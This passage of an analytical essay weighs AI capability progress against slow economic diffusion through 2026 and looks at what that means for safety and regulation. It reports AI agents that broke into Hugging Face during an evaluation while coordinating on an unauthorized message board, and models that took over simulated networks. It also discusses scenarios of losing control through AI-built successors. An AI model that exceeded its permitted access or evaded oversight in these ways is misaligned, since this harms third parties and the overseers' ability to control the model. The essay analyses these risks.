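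AI could also speed up adoption by doing some of the work involved. Amodei gave the example of a company that wants to use a coding agent but has an old program that checks code before release. Someone has to rewrite the program, and the agent can do it once a person asks. People now do much of this work. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. AI that could do these engineers' jobs could help millions of firms too small for such a visit.

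This would raise k itself. If the half-life fell from 20 years to 5, the lag in Cunningham's formula would fall from 18 years to about 6, even with potential output growing by only 5 percent a year. But this speedup applies only to the parts of adoption that AI can do. Amodei's large customers also need approval from their lawyers and security staff. He expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, but not infinitely fast.

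### Evidence that would settle the open questions

The financial dependence is the best supported, because AI companies already plan their purchases around expected revenue. AI research can also clearly get much of its feedback inside a company. It is much less certain whether AI has to learn other jobs by doing them. A reader of the joint statement asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they think it extremely unlikely that AI will handle complicated travel bookings after seeing 10 examples rather than 10,000. Researchers could test directly whether AI needs such experience by giving a system a job with almost no public record, along with the documents and colleagues a new employee would have. If a model that had never done such work became as good as the employee within a few months, general capability would not have to wait for wide adoption. If it needed data from thousands of workplaces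 first, Reed would be right that progress depends on deployment.

To test Cunningham's assumption, researchers would need to know when AI could first do each of many tasks reliably, and how much later it was doing half of that work across the economy. If adoption responds to the size of the gain, the lag should be much shorter for tasks with large savings than for tasks with small ones, but if institutions change at a fixed pace, the lags should be similar. Researchers should also compare tasks that a single manager can hand over to AI with tasks that need a regulator's approval, since the size of the gain may matter a great deal for the former and hardly at all for the latter. Records of use such as OpenAI's provide only the information about adoption. Researchers would also need a date for each capability that doesn't depend on whether anyone has used it, which Narayanan and Kapoor's project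 HAL could provide.

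## What capability and economic data show through 2026

Events in 2026 give rough dates for some capabilities, and most of the year's economic figures are now available. The table's growth, productivity and jobs figures are for the United States.

| Date | What AI could do | Economy and use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks; GDP grows at an annual rate of 0.2% in the fourth quarter |
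| April 2026 | Software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% success | |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach $100 billion in annualized revenue |
| September 2026 | 94% on FrontierMath; solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Third quarter: GDP grows at an annual rate of 4.3%; productivity is 2.1% higher than a year before |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Unemployment is 4.0%; payrolls fall by 6,000 |

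### Mathematics and software

The FrontierMath scores come from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides Navier–Stokes, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November an AI proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

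Progress in software was less spectacular but matters more for the economy. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The evaluation organization METR estimates the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an agent can complete at least 80 percent of the time. Todd writes that this length reached three hours in April, and in October he thought it was on track to reach about six by the end of the year. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though less dependably.

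Mathematics and programming are also the fields where a computer can most easily check the answer, which is harder in most cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues called AI's abilities "jagged" because leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long task. Newer models have probably improved on both. Evidence from 2026 gives fairly clear dates for mathematics and some software work, but none yet for cognitive work as a whole.

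### Growth and the building of data centers

The 4.3 percent growth rate comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). It is an annual rate, meaning how much output would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months. Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. Growth was 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows it at 0.1 percent in early 2025, 4 percent one quarter later and 0.2 percent at the end of that year.

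The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was only 3.4 percent. The 0.9-point revision is about as large as the extra growth that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected from rapid AI progress, though their forecast was for a five-year average.

Some of the growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. GDP includes a data center as investment when a company builds it, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. Brown attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in AI. Messer (2026), founder of the AI company Collective[i], writes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the largest cloud companies spent more than $300 billion on data centers, chips and power in 2025, and that growth would look flatter without that spending.

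GDP statistics have no category for AI, so its share of growth has to be estimated and is easy to overstate. Suppose annual spending on data centers rises by $300 billion in an economy of roughly $32 trillion. That adds about 0.9 percentage points to growth if American suppliers provide everything. If half of the money goes to imported chips and equipment, it adds less than 0.5 points, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If spending stays at the new level the next year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

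The construction boom is an economic effect of AI, but it is weak evidence of diffusion because it reflects what investors expect people to do with AI later.

### Productivity

Output per hour is closer to what the two camps disagree about. It was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the same agency's figure for the third quarter alone, an annual rate of 3.6 percent. Together, the two figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent over the three quarters before. The 3.6 percent was calculated before GDP was revised upward, so it will probably rise.

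More detailed statistics take longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* with results for 2025 on November 20, 2026. On the same schedule, the first such figures for 2026, the year agents became able to do hours of programming, will appear in late 2027.

Productivity statistics can also miss work whose benefits come later. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes five of them from their usual jobs to redesign procedures around AI. Sales fall by 5 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent, even though the new procedures may be very valuable. When the benefits start to arrive, measured productivity rises faster than the company is really improving. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

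Messer thinks the American economy is now in the dip of the J-curve. He compares it with 1987, when the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, about a decade before productivity growth picked up. Messer expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in the statistics, compared with 15 for computers, but that is a guess from someone who sells AI. The J-curve is a good reason not to read too much into weak productivity figures, though they would look just as weak if AI were achieving very little.

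### Jobs and pay

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November for what economists call the wrong reason, a shrinking labor force. The labor force lost 178,000 people that month and a million over the year. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so a low rate could leave out some people who lost their jobs to AI. Aging and lower immigration also shrink the labor force, and one economist Rainey quotes thinks employers are running out of people to hire.

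Payrolls fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The losses were mostly in work that chatbots and coding agents don't do. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transportation and warehousing lost 13,000. Manufacturing added 13,000, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI.

The division of income has changed more. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Rainey's figures are consistent with this decline, since hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent.

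The fall in the national labor share doesn't establish that AI is taking over work. Many economists would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing workers, but it had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, and a boom in chips and data centers also raises profits. If AI were the main cause, the share should have fallen most in the industries that use AI most, and the national figure isn't broken down by industry.

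### How much companies use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

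These surveys count different things. The Census figure gives a corner shop as much weight as a bank, and a business counts as a user even if only one department has tried AI. A daily user may spend two minutes or six hours on it. McKinsey's question comes closest to measuring economic impact, but "any effect" includes very small ones, and managers may not know how much of their profit comes from AI.

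Bengio and colleagues find fast but uneven adoption worldwide. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and they write that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan questioned the comparison with the personal computer in their own essay, although Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it.

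Chatterji and colleagues could measure intensity directly because they had OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise from January 2024 to March 2026. For 1,764 organizations, they matched job titles to usage six months after the organization signed up. For 973 of these, they also used software to sort 8.7 million messages by task.

They found that workplace ChatGPT use was broad and mostly routine. At the average firm, managers and directors made up 24 percent of weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff made up 11 percent. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while executives sent fewer than average. More than half of users had ChatGPT help with documentation or technical writing in a given week.

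Nearly all of the text came from chat and similar tools rather than from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So in early 2026, when agents could do hours of programming on their own, large customers were still mainly using AI to write, summarize and answer questions. This is good evidence of a lag, but the records leave out personal accounts, products built on OpenAI's models and competitors such as Claude Code, so they understate how much companies use agents.

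The study also provides evidence on whether better AI speeds up adoption. Growth in use accelerated in early 2026, at the same time in firms that had joined in different quarters. If firms had only been learning at their own pace, the earlier customers should have accelerated earlier. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected all customers at once. Better models are a likely explanation, but longer answers could produce the same pattern.

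In 2024 the median public company that used ChatGPT Enterprise had revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median company that did not. Adopters had also spent more in earlier years on their organization, research and software. This fits the history of electrification, when motors were most valuable to factories designed for them. The companies that used ChatGPT most also had higher market values per employee, but these data do not show that ChatGPT was the reason.

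### What customers pay

Revenue is in some ways better evidence than surveys, because companies rarely spend large sums on something they don't use. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion is annualized, meaning it projects recent revenue over a full year. It equals about 0.3 percent of US output, though some of the customers are abroad, and about 0.2 percent of the $50 trillion that Patel says companies pay their workers each year.

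A sum this small would hardly affect national output even if customers got several times as much value as they paid for. But if it keeps tripling each year, it will pass $1 trillion around mid-2028, and its effect on output should then be easy to see.

### Todd's scoring of forecasts

Todd compared forecasts from early 2025 onward with what had happened by October 2026. Most of his own numerical forecasts come from LEAP, a monthly expert survey he joined in August 2025.

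| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
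| **Use and revenue** | | |
| Work tasks that AI assists with | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Leading AI companies' annualized revenue | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Possibly lower |
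| **Economy** | | |
| GDP and employment | Todd and most others: no large effects yet | No large effects |

The forecasting errors are largest for capability, and nearly all are underestimates. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. His own forecast for the mathematics problem was a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

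One of Todd's explanations is that each doubling of a benchmark score often takes about the same effort. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent may expect the same effort to raise it from 10 to 12 percent, when it would raise it to 20.

Some forecasts of capability were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined an earlier survey in which the median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60 percent against an actual 72.6 percent), and for the security test Cybench (62 against 82 percent). So some forecasters were doing reasonably well until the end of 2025, and much of the surprise in mathematics came after that.

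Revenue forecasts were closer, but revenue still grew faster than most people expected. Almost everyone correctly predicted no large effects on the economy, but this deserves less credit because the prediction is vague, matches what usually happens over 18 months, and was made by optimists and skeptics alike. A forecaster could also have been right about the economy but wrong about the technology, if slow diffusion canceled out the error.

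### The joint predictions after one year

The joint statement in Asterisk appeared in November 2025. Several of its predictions run to early 2029, so about a third of the period they cover has passed.

The prediction that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by then has already failed. Solving Navier–Stokes and proving the Riemann hypothesis are major discoveries by any ordinary standard. One could object that people still choose many of the problems, or that mathematics is not a science, but the five people who made the prediction did not include either exception. Both camps made this mistake, including the one known for expecting fast progress.

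The failure is weak evidence about the lag, because a proof can be correct and important without requiring anyone to change how they work. It also happened in a field where AI can practice with a computer checking its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore still argue that fields without such checks will take much longer, but they would need to explain why they did not expect this exception.

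The statement also predicted that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and unable to work on its own for long periods. This is now doubtful for software, where agents often complete a day's work, though that depends on what counts as a long period. There is less evidence for most other jobs. The prediction that most existing benchmarks would saturate within a few years is on track.

The economic predictions have held so far. A quarter of businesses use AI, unemployment is 4.0 percent, and growth depends partly on construction, all of which is consistent with gradual adoption. The declining labor share and the shrinking workforce are the most likely early exceptions, but neither has a clear link to AI yet.

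### How each camp reads the gap

Diffusion skeptics see these results as what they predicted. AI went from completing half-hour programming tasks to day-long ones in about a year and solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit did not change. Chatbots have been available for four years, and workers in large companies mostly use them to write and look things up rather than to work in new ways. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework explains this without assuming that the technology is weak.

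Short-timeline forecasters answer that very little time has passed. Agents reached the three-hour mark in April, and the latest GDP figures end in September, which leaves five months for an effect to appear. Amodei expects a lag of one or two years, so he would not expect an effect yet. The AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself in 2027 at the earliest. These forecasters had also already agreed that AI weaker than strong AGI would spread gradually.

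*AI 2027* does not predict a changed economy by now. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Counting from its publication in April 2025, December 2026 would match a point between June and October 2026 in the scenario, when AI has barely affected the wider economy. At the same pace, the world would reach the scenario's January 2028, shortly before robots start building more robots, between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

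Both readings fit the economic data, so the data give little reason to prefer either. The skeptics' reading would be stronger if AI had been able to do most office work for several years, but it hasn't. The capability record does count against people who expected slow impact because they expected slow technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument doesn't depend on slow progress, but their prediction that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years looks harder to defend than it did a year ago.

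Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Agents that finish a day of programming are a step toward this, but a general assistant would also have to do other kinds of tasks, such as booking flights.

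### Data that could tell the readings apart

Software is the best place to look first, because AI can already do much of the work and the industry faces little regulation. If AI sped up only coding, which Narayanan puts at about a third of a project, output per software worker could rise by at most 50 percent. If output per worker rises much more than that before 2030, AI must also be doing the planning, testing and delivery, or companies must have reorganized much faster than he expects. If the gain stays well below 50 percent even though agents can reliably do all of those steps, the skeptics will have strong evidence, because software has unusually few barriers.

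The share of work that AI helps with would have to grow by about 54 percent a year to get from 5.7 percent at the end of 2025 to 50 percent at the end of 2030. Todd's forecast of 12 percent by 2027 is roughly in line with that. But this share includes trivial help, so researchers should also record how much work AI completes without a person redoing it.

Company records like OpenAI's could show whether use jumps when a better model arrives or grows steadily regardless of the model. Jumps would support Patel, who blames missing capability, while steady growth would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Use in the early months of 2026 looks more like a jump, but researchers would need to see the pattern repeat, preferably measured in finished tasks rather than text.

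National growth will be a better guide to AI's economic value once investment in data centers stops rising. If productivity keeps growing faster than before, companies are probably getting value from using AI. If growth falls back as construction levels off, much of the 2026 boom came from building data centers.

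## Which date matters for safety

If the economy responds slowly to AI, governments get more time to prepare for job losses, but not necessarily for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as harm to workers. One criminal with a capable model can do serious damage before any industry has changed, while the risk of mass unemployment grows only as companies adopt AI.

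People who worry about different risks focus on different dates. Short-timeline forecasters mostly focus on when AI will gain dangerous capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how people put AI to use. Others are most concerned about the period after AI has spread through the economy. The capability that matters may also be much narrower than AGI, since a system that can break into a company's network is dangerous even if it can't do routine tasks such as booking a flight.

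### Harm from a single capable system

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker needs only one system that works. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks improved very quickly in 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can take them over without human help. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that these two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest network in every completed run. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. In April, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken over only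 a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power. Twelve successes in a row would not be very surprising even if the true success rate were only about 80 percent. The test was also easier than a real attack, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks, so the result is a better guide to what OpenAI's staff, or someone who stole the model, could do. It does not show what a customer could do with the public version.

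In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were not part of a released product, and no customer had asked for the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

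Other companies had similar problems on a smaller scale. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. None of these incidents required a company outside the AI industry to change how it works.

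### AI research done by AI

An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain reaches superintelligence this way before most of the economy has changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

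To measure another part of AI research, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a speedup in real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was.

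In another experiment, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 percent, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, where it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-size models.

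An AI that designed its own successor would also need good judgment about what to try next. To test this, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the choices of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64 percent of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, the AI's choice won only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers go off course at one decision in five, these figures imply that the April model would improve on about 29 percent of all their decisions.

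These results come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and Claude did some of the grading, but they suggest that people now contribute mainly direction and review. Anthropic also found that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing a lot of code. If direction and review originally took a tenth of the time, research could become at most ten times faster, even if AI did everything else instantly. That would still be an enormous change, and it wouldn't require hospitals or courts to adopt AI.

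Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, AI progress stalls while today's models spread through the economy. In the second, which is where Anthropic thinks current trends lead, AI does most of the research while people still choose its goals. In the third, AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could then get worse with each generation until people lose control.

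Even then, Anthropic does not expect factories, markets or governments to change immediately. For example, more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". People could therefore lose control of AI while employment and output still looked normal. The joint statement takes this possibility seriously enough to call for governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

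### How long attackers take to catch up

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a dangerous capability often helps defenders more than attackers. They give the example of fuzzers, programs that look for software flaws by trying huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them to fix their own software and had an advantage because they knew it better than attackers did.

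Events in the fall of 2026 gave this view some support. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at a record pace. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

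Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using cheap open models, among other tools, to exploit familiar weaknesses faster. Attackers have a diffusion lag too, but it seems to be months rather than decades. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed. If it were 6 to 10 months again, open models would match the December results between June and October 2027, though the institute warns that they may not keep up with the most recent jumps.

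Attackers also have fewer reasons to be careful. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's computers, the attacker loses little, but the hospital can't take that risk with its own agent. For cyberattacks, the important date is therefore when a capable model reaches attackers, which may be less than a year after a company first builds it. A runaway research program could begin even sooner, because the company already has the model and the computers.

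### Risks that depend on how people use AI

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They base this on a distinction between capability and power. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that those who fear superintelligence expect highly capable AI to gain power whatever people do, and so try to align it with human interests first. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what AI systems can control.

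Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations, for ordinary business reasons, to make AI systems earn trust by working well on less important tasks first. If a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before letting it run anything important. The two also point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was the most cautious of four leading companies and became the most successful. Cruise lost its license after being more aggressive, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

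On misuse, they argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Training it to refuse harmful requests will therefore either block useful work or fail to stop a determined attacker. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work better, because they stop the attack wherever the email came from.

This account works well for products that companies sell, but less well for AI companies' own use of their models. A car company whose cars cause accidents loses customers and may lose its license. An AI company that gives agents too much access during research may speed up its work, while any harm falls on others and may never become public.

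### Whether internal use counts as deployment

If deployment means offering users a product, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that risks arise only at deployment. The Hugging Face break-in happened without deployment in that sense, and an intelligence explosion inside one company would too.

They could reasonably answer that letting agents act on real computers is a kind of deployment, whoever owns the computers. Their framework focuses on how much power people give an AI system, and a company's staff can give it a great deal. On this reading, the July incident supports their view, because the agents did harm only once they could reach the internet and other people's systems. Better limits on access might have prevented that harm.

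The principle holds under this broader definition, but most of the delay that makes it reassuring disappears. A company can start using a model internally on the day it is finished, with no sales contract, insurer or regulator to slow it down. The paperclip robot is supposed to fail an early test harmlessly, but when OpenAI's agents failed an early test, they harmed another company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

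If internal use counts as deployment, the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for hospitals and banks should apply in AI laboratories first. Companies would give research agents only the access they need, record what they do and have people approve changes to the systems that train or monitor them. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring a new model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. The company also monitors everything its agents do, including their written reasoning.

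Narayanan and Kapoor also consider what happens inside laboratories, and in *AGI is not a milestone* they call for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They still call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. The July incident shows that agents can cause serious harm that no user intended, but not that they would seek power over people, so whether catastrophic misalignment is a real risk remains open.

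### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They list four kinds of measures:

- strengthening institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press and fair labor markets
- building expertise, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical staff in government
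- preparing for specific dangers with early warning systems, incident reports and help for defenders
- spreading AI widely, including through open models, and dividing oversight among several regulators

In their view, only the fourth kind could make matters worse if AI becomes superintelligent. They reject nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few companies or countries. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and they think restrictions could delay competitors by a few months at most. A society that relied on those restrictions would have few other defenses if one model leaked.

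Their plan for defending against biological weapons shows how resilience works. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

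But resilience also has to diffuse. Schools, hospitals and power companies would have to find and fix their weaknesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such organizations to take decades to make full use of AI. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, uses AI to find flaws so that others can fix them. In its first weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and fixing them became the bottleneck. If defenders need years to fix the flaws AI finds and attackers need only months to exploit them, slow diffusion makes society less safe.

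Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They do not expect the transition to be smooth, and they accept that briefly restricting access could give defenders a head start. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Their best reply is that restrictions would not remove the need for this work, since capable models will spread anyway. This argument is convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where defenders know roughly what they are protecting. Resilience would help less against a misaligned superintelligence, which might find weaknesses nobody has thought of.

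### Risks that depend on how far AI spreads

Mass job loss requires employers to use AI in place of people, so its date depends on diffusion. Workers and governments will have decades to adjust if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, but may have only a few years after AGI arrives if Cunningham is right.

People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes a path on which AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. This could help them see their situation more clearly, but it could also leave AI systems deciding what people see and trust. Each step might look sensible, since an office saves money by letting AI handle routine decisions. But a society that did this everywhere might find it hard to reverse, and no single company or model would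 be responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor think problems of this kind would matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They compare these problems to the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution, which arose because people used machines to advance their own interests.

Even if these risks develop slowly, governments may need to act before they see harm, because the people who gain from a change also gain influence over the rules. A company that employs few people and earns a tenth of national income would be much harder to regulate than the same company ten years earlier. It is also harder to protect workers' bargaining power after employers no longer need them.

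Power can become concentrated before AI changes the wider economy, because adoption by a single organization can be enough. A company whose AI far surpassed everyone else's could become very powerful before other firms had adopted any. A government could use AI to watch its whole population while private companies were still testing chatbots. Anthropic mentions surveillance as a danger even if people continue to direct AI research. Concentration of wealth through ordinary markets takes longer, because customers have to buy a great deal of AI first.

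### A silent explosion or a turbocharged economy

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the order of events can matter as much as the dates. It compares two paths that resemble the main forecasts in this debate. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI takes over more and more work in many industries before the intelligence explosion.

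| | Silent intelligence explosion | Turbocharged economy |
|---|---|---|
| The world when AGI arrives | Much like today's, with the same main institutions | Richer, with many people out of work and possibly different groups in power |
| What people have learned | Little about living with autonomous AI | How to manage roughly human-level agents, by trial and error |
| Political attention to AI | Probably low | High, though perhaps not focused on safety |
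| Useful preparation now | Automating safety research and planning a coordinated slowdown | Laws for AI agents and protection against governments losing control |

Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous because people would face the hardest problem first, without the experience, money or tools that earlier changes might have given them. The turbocharged economy is also dangerous, because unemployment and new weapons could leave governments too weak or distracted to deal with superintelligence. But by then people would have seen agents fail many times in ordinary jobs, when the mistakes were still small enough to correct.

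Forethought doubts the silent path is likely enough to deserve most of the attention it gets. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so AI somewhat weaker than AGI should already be able to change a lot. Forethought also expects people to adopt a product quickly once it becomes reliable and cheap enough, as they did with smartphones.

Slow diffusion makes the silent path more likely if capabilities continue to improve quickly. A reader who accepts both Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy and Kokotajlo's forecast for AI research should expect something close to that path. Slow diffusion would protect jobs, but it would also give people less practice at handling capable AI before it became dangerous.

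The events of 2026 fit neither path exactly. As on the silent path, AI made major discoveries and became much better at hacking while most of the economy changed little. But the explosion has not happened, and the year was not silent, since outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident and a government institute published its cyber results. People learned from both because the organizations involved disclosed them, which companies do not always have to do.

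Forethought suggests that people could try to avoid the silent path by speeding up other uses of AI, especially tools that help people coordinate or do safety research. This may make sense for specific tools, but faster adoption in general also helps pay for better models, so it could bring the intelligence explosion closer while preparing people for it.

### Which laws apply before release

The point in a model's life at which an AI law starts to apply determines which risks the law can address. In early December 2026, several bills before the US Congress used different points. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This could keep dangerous models from the public, but approval would come too late to prevent harm from internal use or from an evaluation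 that goes wrong.

An approval requirement might even lengthen the period of internal use. If approval took six months, a company could spend those months using its best model for research while outsiders knew little about it. The need for revenue would give the company a reason to apply quickly, but not to stop using the model in the meantime.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar limit. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers believed the exemption covered the agents' attacks. Reuters reported that by December the Commission was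 planning formal investigations of both companies.

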